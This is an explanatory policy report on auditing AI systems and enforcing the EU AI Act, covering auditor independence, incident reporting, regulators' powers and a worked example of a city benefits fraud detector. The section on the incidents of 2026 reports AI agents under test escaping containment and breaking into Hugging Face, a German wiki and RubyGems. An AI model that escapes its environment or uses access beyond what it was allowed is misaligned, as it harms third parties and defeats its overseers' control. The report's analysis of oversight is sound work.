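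The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train staff, route complaints properly, and hold interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Gerchick and colleagues wrote in a 2025 article that they knew of no enforcement action under the law. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. These changes could fix the weak reviews and lost complaints, but they would not add a minimum ratio to the law or stop employers from choosing their auditors.

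### Audits of the largest platforms

The yearly audits under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) go further than New York's. They cover the largest platforms' risk assessments and their other main duties. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, must not serve more than ten years in a row, and must not accept a fee that depends on the result. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or justify not doing so.

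In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) worry about who will carry out audits. Academics and campaigners developed many of the methods for testing algorithms, but the established audit firms have the staff and the clients. Terzis and colleagues warn that these firms may standardise audits until they are no longer ambitious, or weaken them by handing the work to subcontractors with tight deadlines. The DSA also gives platforms wide freedom in how they assess their risks, so an auditor could confirm that a platform followed a sensible procedure without testing whether it recommends harmful material to children.

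Platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. EY had audited Meta and Google, and KPMG had audited TikTok, so established firms did take much of the market. The auditors concluded that platforms were failing some of their duties, so auditors will sometimes criticise the companies that pay them. It is harder to know what the auditors missed. Gujarat's auditors also reported some violations, and only the back-checks revealed how many they had left out. The DSA does not provide for routine back-checks, although the Commission can investigate a platform itself.

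### A design for outside oversight

Raji and colleagues propose a public oversight board for AI auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been earning consulting fees from it and was afraid of losing a lucrative client. A board for AI could discipline auditors, decide whether they must rotate, and stop them from selling other services to the companies they examine. The main parts of the design draw on evidence from other fields:

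| Part of the design | Proposal | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Ask precise questions, and use complaints to decide whom to audit | Complaints about nursing homes predicted later inspection results, but people in poorer areas complain less about problems in their streets |
| Independence | Let a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or pay from a central fund | Gujarat's auditors reported more truthfully; studies of mandatory rotation gave mixed results |
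| Access | Vet auditors and give them protected access, through an intermediary if necessary | Established audit systems routinely open confidential information to auditors |
| Competence | Train and accredit auditors to common standards | Food inspectors disagreed 60 per cent of the time about the same conditions, and training with peer review made them more consistent |
| Follow-up | Register every report, publish at least a summary, and repeat the audit | Repeated audits showed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after promising to stop |

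The register would have helped in New York, where researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and employers sometimes replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. But it would also make employers more afraid to publish a bad result. American accounting law offers a compromise, under which the board keeps certain defects it finds in an audit firm's work out of its public report if the firm corrects them within 12 months. A similar rule for AI would give companies a reason to fix a biased tool instead of hiding the audit, although candidates the tool had already rejected might never learn that it was biased.

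Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective and that the parts of the design may work only together. For example, an independent auditor without access has little to report. The proposal also needs public money. A board that only collects reports would repeat the New York department's mistake on a larger scale.

### The case for checking in-house

Companies can make a reasonable case for doing much of this work themselves. Their staff know the system, can test it before launch, and can fix what they find the same week. If an outside auditor arrives after launch, people may be exposed to a fault for months. Outside scrutiny is also expensive. One study put the average cost of complying with American financial reporting rules at $2.2 million for a listed company, far more than a firm with 20 employees could pay. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has suggested that company audits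 could work better than regulation if outside watchdogs and shareholders took an interest.

These are good arguments for having internal audits, which Raji and colleagues agree are valuable, but much weaker arguments for relying on internal audits alone. A company can ignore or silence its own auditors. Raji and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of researchers who had criticised large language models, and reports that Facebook suppressed staff warnings about bias and misinformation. Internal teams also tend to examine what is easy to measure, and they rarely tell outsiders what they found.

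Lam and colleagues propose that the company test its own system and hand over the evidence, and that an outside auditor check the quality of that evidence against published criteria. This costs less than testing everything again. They add that auditors who run the tests themselves may find it hard to judge their own work impartially, but admit that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. They have a commercial interest in the question through BABL AI, which produced 16 per cent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

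The old audit reports in Gujarat had the right format and plausible figures, and an inspector who read them at a desk could easily have approved them. Only fresh readings showed that they were false. An outside auditor could therefore review all of a company's evidence and also rerun a random sample of its tests, without telling the company in advance which ones. For the fraud detector, that might mean testing it on closed claims taken directly from the city's files. The company could still do most of the testing itself, and would have a reason to do it honestly.

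### Auditing frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are harder to audit than a firm that sells one scoring system, because much of the risk depends on how the companies behave. An auditor would want to know whether thieves could steal the model, whether staff ran the safety tests the company promised, and what managers did when a test went badly. Querying the model can't answer these questions, so the auditor needs internal records and interviews with staff.

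In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. The lowest is a short examination of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Stating the level would help readers tell a brief test from a thorough investigation. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and the EU's AI Office can evaluate models itself.

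An audit's criteria may be its weakest point. If a developer writes its own safety framework and the auditor checks only whether the developer followed it, a developer that promises little will pass easily. The auditor could avoid this by also judging the framework against an outside standard, but experts still disagree about what an adequate standard would contain.

Independence is difficult because there are few frontier developers and few people qualified to audit them. An audit firm with three possible clients has a strong reason not to offend any of them. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little with so few firms to choose from, and developers would worry about an auditor who had recently worked for a competitor. But a regulator could collect a fee from each developer, pay the auditors itself, and have its own staff repeat some of the tests without warning.

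## How do authorities learn of failures after deployment?

Authorities usually learn of an AI failure because someone reports it to them. An annual audit can miss a fault that begins after the auditor leaves, and an impact assessment describes a system before anyone has used it. The EU therefore requires providers to monitor their products after sale and to report serious incidents. The first test of these rules came in 2026, when AI systems under development broke into other organisations' computers. Outsiders did much to expose what had happened.

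### What a forecast cannot cover

When the invented benefits office writes its FRIA in early 2028, it can only describe the version of the fraud detector on sale at the time. The autumn update changes the model, and the officials and claimants change too. A new official may treat the score as a verdict, or a factory closure may bring in claimants whose wages are unlike any in the training data. Some harms also take time to appear. A tenant who misses eleven weeks of housing benefit may lose the flat a year later, and neighbours who hear about it may stop claiming, which the system's records won't show.

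Even a fault that somebody is looking for can take months to detect. Suppose 4 per cent of the city's honest claimants, or 1,568 a year, are on weekly pay, and the update raises the share of them wrongly flagged from 5 to 10 per cent. Wrongful flags in this group would rise from about 1.5 a week to three. The office's total would rise from 49 flags a week to just under 51, but chance alone often moves that total by seven or so, so officials could not detect the fault from the total. An official who counted wrongful flags by type of pay would find about 24 in eight weeks instead of 12, an increase that chance would produce in only about one in 700 such periods. But this count would take longer than eight weeks, because the office learns that a flag was wrong only after investigating it.

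### The provider's monitoring

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. Whether anyone counts flags by type of pay depends largely on this plan and on whether the city sends its results to the company.

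The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for these plans. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems. The stated aim is flexibility, but an authority comparing the plans of three companies that sell fraud detectors may find that each company measures something different. The Commission could prevent this by listing in its guidance a few figures that every plan should include, such as errors for each affected group, although companies would not have to follow it.

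### What counts as a serious incident

Monitoring mostly informs the provider. Article 73 requires the provider to tell the authorities as well if there is a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
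- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague. The terms matter because, as *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out, the judgement that an incident is serious triggers the whole procedure.

The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form in autumn 2025. The guidance explains what makes an incident serious, how to judge whether the AI caused it, and when a provider counts as aware of it, according to a summary by Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*). Under the draft, property damage is assessed by how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The reporting duty begins on the same dates as the other high-risk duties.

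The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and within a fixed limit after becoming aware of it. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for developers, sets out the limits in Article 73, and the Commission's code of practice has its own for the most powerful general-purpose models:

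| Rule | Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73, high-risk systems | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Article 73, high-risk systems | Death | 10 days |
| Article 73, high-risk systems | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| Code of practice, general-purpose models | Cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Code of practice, general-purpose models | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

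Under Article 73, a provider can meet the reporting deadline with an incomplete report and finish it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, but it has no deadline for reviewing a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

The fault in the fraud detector might never reach that stage, because the definition of a serious incident suits a crash or an explosion better than a small rise in an error rate. Nobody has died, and the city can pay back the missing benefit, so the company would probably have to report the fault only if it breached a duty that protects fundamental rights. That could happen if most claimants on weekly pay were women and the pattern amounted to indirect discrimination. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and then the authority, but the benefits office would first have to recognise one, and each case on its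 own looks like a late payment.

The 2026 amendments changed who receives some reports. Providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office must report to that office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an Irish company's system harms people in Portugal, the new provision has the office inform the Irish authority but doesn't mention the Portuguese one. The fraud detector's maker would still report to the national authority.

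### The duty on powerful general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had such a mandate, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

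In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports too. The form states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should reassure companies a little, although it does not rule out a fine.

### Whistleblowers, customers and outsiders

Since August 2026 the AI Office has also run channels for people who know something that the provider has not reported. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, describes a secure and confidential tool for people who work with AI providers and a separate one for downstream companies, which build products on someone else's model. These companies can complain about a model's technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. A third channel takes complaints from the public.

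Employees who report their employer and companies that report their supplier both risk retaliation. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive, which forbids retaliation, to people who report breaches of the Act. This may give little protection to an engineer employed in San Francisco under American law. A small company may hesitate to report the supplier whose model its only product runs on, and the Act gives it no comparable protection.

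Researchers and journalists can investigate without anyone's permission, but they need evidence. When an AI system fails on the open internet, it leaves traces that outsiders can find, whereas the fraud detector's mistakes are recorded in the benefits office's files and in letters to individual claimants. The outsider most likely to notice a pattern is an adviser at a tenants' association who sees thirty such letters in a month, and the AI Act gives that adviser no way to check the suspicion against the city's records.

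### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and records that OpenAI did not notice for days. Hugging Face detected it independently. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Two earlier cases involving OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) became public in September.

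| Incident | How it came to light | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months in the spring | Outside researchers | Yes, but the Commission would not say when |
| OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May | Outside researchers | None by mid-September |
| OpenAI models entered Hugging Face's systems in July | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI disclosed its part | Yes |

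Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the takeover of the German wiki to the EU. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) both cite Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, as confirming that the Commission had received a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published some days later, lists the wiki among the cases that OpenAI did not report. Regnier's on-the-record statement is the better evidence. The filing date would matter more than the fact of filing, because OpenAI's leaders knew of the takeover weeks before the company said anything publicly.

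OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, so Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, was not quite fair when he complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post." He also called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Even after the notification, the EU depended on the company for information almost as much as before. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, notes in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that almost everything known about the incident comes from the company responsible for it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that EU law does not require an independent investigation after a report. In California, officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a report.

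Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an unreleased internal one. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable, though the next one may not be. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, which supports their view of this case. The exemption will be much harder to get around if a future escape involves only unreleased models. Developers test their most capable models before release, so the law may be weakest at the stage when an escape would be most dangerous.

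### The Commission's questions

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright from leading developers, whom it did not publicly name. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October it approached OpenAI and Anthropic by name. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

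By late November the Commission had asked for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Four months after the breach, officials still had to ask for the number of incidents, which a working reporting system would have given them.

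On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The investigators might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would directly test the research exemption.

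### What makes a company report?

A reporting deadline helps only once the company knows about the incident and accepts that it is serious. OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for weaknesses to exploit, so it may sincerely have thought there was nothing to report. Discussing the wiki case, where nobody demonstrated any measurable harm, The Next Web notes that no deadline clearly applies when a model does something unintended that has no concrete consequence. Such near misses could warn an authority before serious harm occurs, but Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies now decide how, when and what to report.

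Penalties can make a company more or less likely to report a failure it knows about. Suppose investigation and repairs cost €2 million, the fine for the underlying fault is €10 million, and the extra fine for hiding it is €15 million. A company that reports the fault pays €12 million. One that stays silent pays €27 million if the fault is discovered and nothing otherwise, so silence is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is below 12 ÷ 27, or about 44 per cent.

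| Change to the rules | Cost of reporting | Cost if caught hiding | Silence is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €12m | €27m | 44 per cent |
| Double the fine for the fault | €22m | €37m | 59 per cent |
| Double the fine for hiding it | €12m | €42m | 29 per cent |
| Halve the fine for the fault if the company reports it | €7m | €27m | 26 per cent |

Heavier fines for faults may make companies more careful to prevent them, but they also give companies more reason to hide the faults that occur. An authority that wants companies to report failures should punish concealment more heavily than error and reduce fines for prompt reports. It can also use whistleblowers and researchers to make discovery more likely, since a company that expects an outsider to find the incident anyway has much less to gain by waiting. This argument is based on incentives rather than evidence about how AI companies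 behave, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no comprehensive analysis of when each design of reporting system is appropriate.

Near misses should have lighter reporting requirements. If companies had to report every odd action by an AI agent in full, the AI Office would receive more reports than it could handle. The Office could instead ask for a short monthly list and promise not to fine a company for anything on the list that harmed nobody. In September, OpenAI announced a framework to speed up its reports of misaligned behaviour, but a company can change its own framework at any time.

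### Reopening the assessment

An incident report should also lead to changes in the assessment that missed the incident. The law partly requires this of providers. Taylor Wessing explain that after reporting an incident, the provider must immediately investigate it, assess the risk and correct the fault. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could compromise a later inquiry into the causes without first telling the authorities.

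The GDPR requires an organisation to review its data protection impact assessment when the risk changes, but Article 27 of the AI Act leaves deployers to judge whether their fundamental rights impact assessment needs updating, and it does not mention incidents. A national law could require deployers to update the assessment after every serious incident and send the new version to the authority.

In the city's case, the benefits office would have to revisit two statements in its FRIA. It had named people with irregular earnings as a group at risk without counting how many were wrongly flagged, and it had relied on an official who cleared hardly anyone. The revised FRIA would add the count and a second reviewer, and the office would not stop payments to people on weekly pay until the company had repaired the update. Other towns may have installed the same update. Article 20 requires the company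 to tell them about the repair where applicable, and the authority could then ask each of them for a revised FRIA, even where nobody has complained.

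## What powers do the EU's enforcers have, and how have they used them?

The authorities that enforce the AI Act can demand documents and data, test systems, order repairs and take products off the market. By early December 2026 they appeared to have used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information. Which authority is responsible depends on the product and on who made it:

| Enforcer | Whom it supervises | Main articles |
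|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities | Providers and deployers of most AI systems, including the invented city and the company that sold it the fraud detector | 74 and 79–83 |
| The Commission, through its AI Office | Providers of general-purpose models | 91–93 |
| The AI Office, in place of a national authority | Companies that build systems on their own models, and providers of AI in the largest platforms and search engines | 75–75d |

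### What a national authority can demand

National enforcement of the AI Act builds on product safety law, which also covers toys and electrical goods. That law lets market surveillance authorities demand documents, inspect premises without warning and test products. The AI Act extends these powers to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, so an inspector can question a benefits office as well as the company that sold it the software.

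Article 74 adds powers designed for AI. The provider of a high-risk system must give the authority full access to its documentation and its training and testing data. The authority can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after testing and the other evidence have proved insufficient. This restriction protects trade secrets and does little to hinder inspectors, because they usually learn more about a scoring system by running it than by reading its code.

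Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights often know more about discrimination than product inspectors. Under the European Union's 2026 amending regulation, they can ask the market surveillance authority for any document that the Act requires, and the authority must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents are not enough to show whether a system discriminates, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a test. They also keep any power they have under other laws to question an organisation directly.

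### From suspicion to withdrawal

In November 2028, an adviser at a tenants' association who has seen thirty similar letters in a month complains to the authority about the city's fraud detector. An official looks up the city's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The letters suggest that people with irregular earnings, one of the groups listed in the FRIA as at risk, are being harmed, and that the promised human review is not working. Together, the letters and the FRIA give the authority sufficient reason to suspect a risk to fundamental rights, so Article 79 requires it to evaluate the system.

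The authority obtains both versions of the software from the company and last year's claims from the city, then runs both versions on those claims. Among honest claimants on weekly pay, the old version flags about 78 and the new one about 157. The inspectors cannot tell exactly which claimants were honest, but because both versions scored the same people, only the update can explain the increase in flags for people on weekly pay. The test might take a few days, whereas the benefits office would have needed more than eight weeks to notice the same pattern in its own results.

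A doubled error rate does not by itself break the law, so the authority has to connect it to a duty. Suppose the company's own risk file listed irregular wages as a likely source of error, but the company released the update without testing it on people who have them. That would breach the duty to manage foreseeable risks. The authority can then order the company to correct the system, withdraw it or recall it. Several time limits apply from this point:

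| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The company responds to the proposed order | At least 10 working days, unless the case is urgent |
| The company carries out the order | At most 15 working days |
| If it does not, the authority bans the system nationally, and other countries or the Commission may object | 3 months |
| If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified | 6 months after the authority reports the ban |

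Retraining the model could easily take longer than 15 working days, but the company could restore the earlier version in an afternoon. If the company refuses and nobody objects to the national ban, the ban counts as justified and the other member states must restrict the system too. If someone objects and the Commission decides against the ban, the authority must lift it.

Under the AI Act, withdrawal prevents a system from reaching new customers, while a recall returns it to the provider or takes it out of service. An order that only withdrew the fraud detector would still let the city use its copy on the claimants.

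Even without objections, the company's time to respond and to comply adds up to five weeks after the evaluation. Article 26 offers claimants faster protection, because it requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system once it has reason to think that using it as instructed endangers people. Once the authority shows the benefits office its test results, the office has that reason and would have to stop using the scores, whether or not the company accepts the findings.

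### When the fault is in the label, the result or the paperwork

Suppose instead that the company had said its product was not high-risk because it only sorted claims for officials to read. Article 80 lets the authority check that classification. The product profiles claimants, so the exception for low-risk systems does not cover it, and the authority would order the company to meet all the high-risk requirements. The authority can use the EU database to find such cases, but an inspector now has to ask the provider for its reasons before judging whether they are plausible.

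Article 82 covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement of the Act but are still dangerous. The company might have tested its product properly, written clear instructions and declared that it flags 5 per cent of honest claimants. If the city had only one overworked official reviewing the flags, it would still stop paying the rent of people who had done nothing wrong. After consulting the relevant rights body, the authority can order the company or the city to remove the risk, and the Commission then reviews the order.

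Article 82 is the closest the Act comes to a duty to achieve a result. An authority could use it to tell the city to hire a second reviewer or stop using the scores, and a candid FRIA would be the authority's best evidence. But an authority would need some confidence to use this power against a public body that had followed all the rules.

Article 83 covers missing formalities, such as the CE mark, the declaration of conformity, the technical documentation or the entry in the EU database. If the provider does not supply what is missing, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system. The article does not list a missing fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), so the authority would have to rely on its general power to make an organisation end a breach, and on whatever penalty national law provides. A poor FRIA is even harder to act on, because Article 27 sets no quality standard beyond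 its six headings. If the document is bland but complete, the authority will usually do better to test the system than to argue about the text.

### How the Commission investigates a model

For general-purpose models, the Commission can request documents and information from the provider under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can prompt such an investigation by issuing an alert. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request can face a fine.

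*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how evaluations work. Evaluators can demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and access to the computers that run it. They can also inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. Their access can equal or exceed what the provider gives its own employees. The European Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could learn from the logs what the evaluators were testing for and prepare its next model to pass.

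The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate the models. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Past contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, probably unavoidably, since so few people can do these evaluations. The provider can object to an expert but cannot choose one. In this respect the rules resemble the reformed pollution audits in Gujarat more than the yearly audits of large platforms.

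In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. If it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The ordinary procedure is slower:

1. The Commission opens proceedings and later sends the company its preliminary findings.
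2. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
3. The company can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file, apart from the Commission's internal papers.
4. The Commission closes the case or adopts a decision, which the company can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice.

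The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. A company therefore gains little by stalling in the hope that the case will expire.

### Systems that the AI Office supervises itself

If a large AI developer had built the city's fraud detector on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the developer and the national authority would supervise only the city. Article 75 gives the AI Office this role so that one body can examine both the model and the product built on it. National authorities remain in charge where they already have specialist supervisors or where the work is especially sensitive. These exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, as well as some systems that police forces, border authorities and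 financial institutions provide.

The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, and Articles 75a to 75d set out how it may use the main ones. It can send a simple request for information, which a company may decline to answer, or issue a binding decision that requires the company to provide it. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission for a search, the judge may check that the search is not arbitrary or excessive but may not decide whether it is necessary.

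Officials can enter only premises in the EU, so for a developer that does most of its work in California, two other powers will often matter more. The AI Office can order a company to open its system for examination and explain how it works, and it can order the company to keep any data needed for the case. An order to keep data could save logs that the company could otherwise delete after six months. The AI Office can also bring in outside experts and auditors, or investigators from national authorities that agree to lend them.

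A company under investigation can offer commitments, such as a promise to test each update on people with irregular earnings before releasing it. If the AI Office thinks the commitments are good enough, it can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change, the company breaks its promise, or the company gave misleading information. Commitments can fix a fault much sooner than a long dispute would. But the case ends without a finding that the company broke the law, and the AI Office has to judge a technical promise that it may not have the staff to monitor.

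Before deciding that a company broke the law, the AI Office must send it preliminary findings, explain what it wants the company to do, and hear the company's defence. It must publish its decisions and any binding commitments, with the company's name. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of a decision, and it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

A national authority that suspects such a developer can send the AI Office a reasoned request to investigate. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't. Four months is longer than the eleven weeks the woman in the example went without housing benefit, and any investigation would only then begin. In the meantime, the national authority could still order the city to stop using the scores.

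### What authorities can enforce before December 2027

Much of the Act remains in force despite the postponement of the high-risk duties. Authorities can act against prohibited practices, such as scoring people's social behaviour and treating them badly in an unrelated area as a result. They can also enforce the transparency rules for chatbots and synthetic images, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

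National authorities can in principle already use Article 79 against a dangerous AI system, because the 2026 amendments postponed the duties on high-risk systems but not the chapter on enforcement. But authorities have to evaluate the system against the Act's requirements, and a system that scores benefit claims has almost none to meet until December 2027. If a city used such a system today, the data protection authority would be better placed to intervene, because the GDPR already applies.

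### The first requests for information

The AI Office spent the year before August 2026 mostly talking to companies. The European Commission says it prefers these "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The missing information included the summary of training data that the Act requires every provider to publish.

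On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the document was more complicated than its title, "Simple request for information", suggested. His firm represents providers of general-purpose models and saw the process from their side. In his reading, the AI Office now expects providers to have worked out whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluating the model and reducing its risks.

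The Commission confirmed the requests publicly on 1 September. They went to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish technology site. One set of questions covered the safety of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and transparency, and was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives 1 September as the date the Commission sent the requests, probably confusing the announcement with the sending.)

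Under the new rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for giving a false answer. The older rules for models do not distinguish simple requests from other requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. The word "simple" may therefore have misled some companies about whether they had to answer.

The Commission's public language then became tougher. On 11 September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also said that the Act was "fully enforced", which was inaccurate because most of the high-risk duties were still more than a year away. The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins. Afterwards, in October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's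 vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office's requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Euronews, relayed by Bot Mutiny).

By early December no EU or national authority appeared to have published a decision finding a breach of the Act. Four months is not long for a new regulator, and losing a weak first case in court would do lasting damage. But most of what the AI Office knows still comes from the companies it supervises. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament call on the EU to check companies' claims itself, for example about evaluation results and the computing power they use. Article 92 would allow the Commission to do much of that, but it has not announced an evaluation under those powers.

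### Who is available to do the work

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is roughly one person for each provider that received a request in August, and evaluating a single advanced model can occupy a whole team. The AI Office has other staff, but this is the unit that would have to test a company's claims.

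Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy and helped organise the open letter, judged the planned staff and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Lawfare reports. The Commission has added some expertise. Professor Abate, a specialist in the safety and control of AI systems, will support the testing of models as lead scientific adviser, according to the Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

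The 2026 amendments require the AI Office to have "adequate resources" but leave the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process. They also let the AI Office charge companies for the cost of investigating them if it finds that they broke the rules. These charges could help pay for a large case, but only after the AI Office has won it, and they don't cover checks that find nothing wrong.

The national picture is less clear. In mid-August, 高 was still citing Marcelin's March count, which found only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of contact points. The list may understate progress, because a country can choose its authorities before it reports a contact point to the Commission. In November, member states exchanged experiences of market surveillance at a meeting of the AI Board, where they coordinate their work, so some authorities are evidently active. The list also doesn't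 show whether an authority employs anyone who could rerun a fraud detector on last year's claims.

### Brussels or the member states?

The case for central enforcement is strongest for general-purpose models. The same model is sold in every member state, so 27 authorities would have to ask the same company the same questions. Few people know how to evaluate these models, and dividing these experts among 27 offices would leave most offices with too few to work effectively. Central enforcement also avoids differences between national authorities, and researchers cited by Marcelin expect national enforcement of the AI Act to be uneven. A company could face a careful inspector in one country and none in another.

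National authorities are better placed to supervise a system once it is in use. An inspector in the city's own country can read the letters to claimants, understands the benefit rules and can visit the office. A banking supervisor already knows how lenders use credit scores. Having several authorities also helps when one is slow or timid, because the others can still act in their own markets. But the AI Office alone supervises some systems, and if it declines to investigate their developer, national authorities cannot do so under the AI Act.

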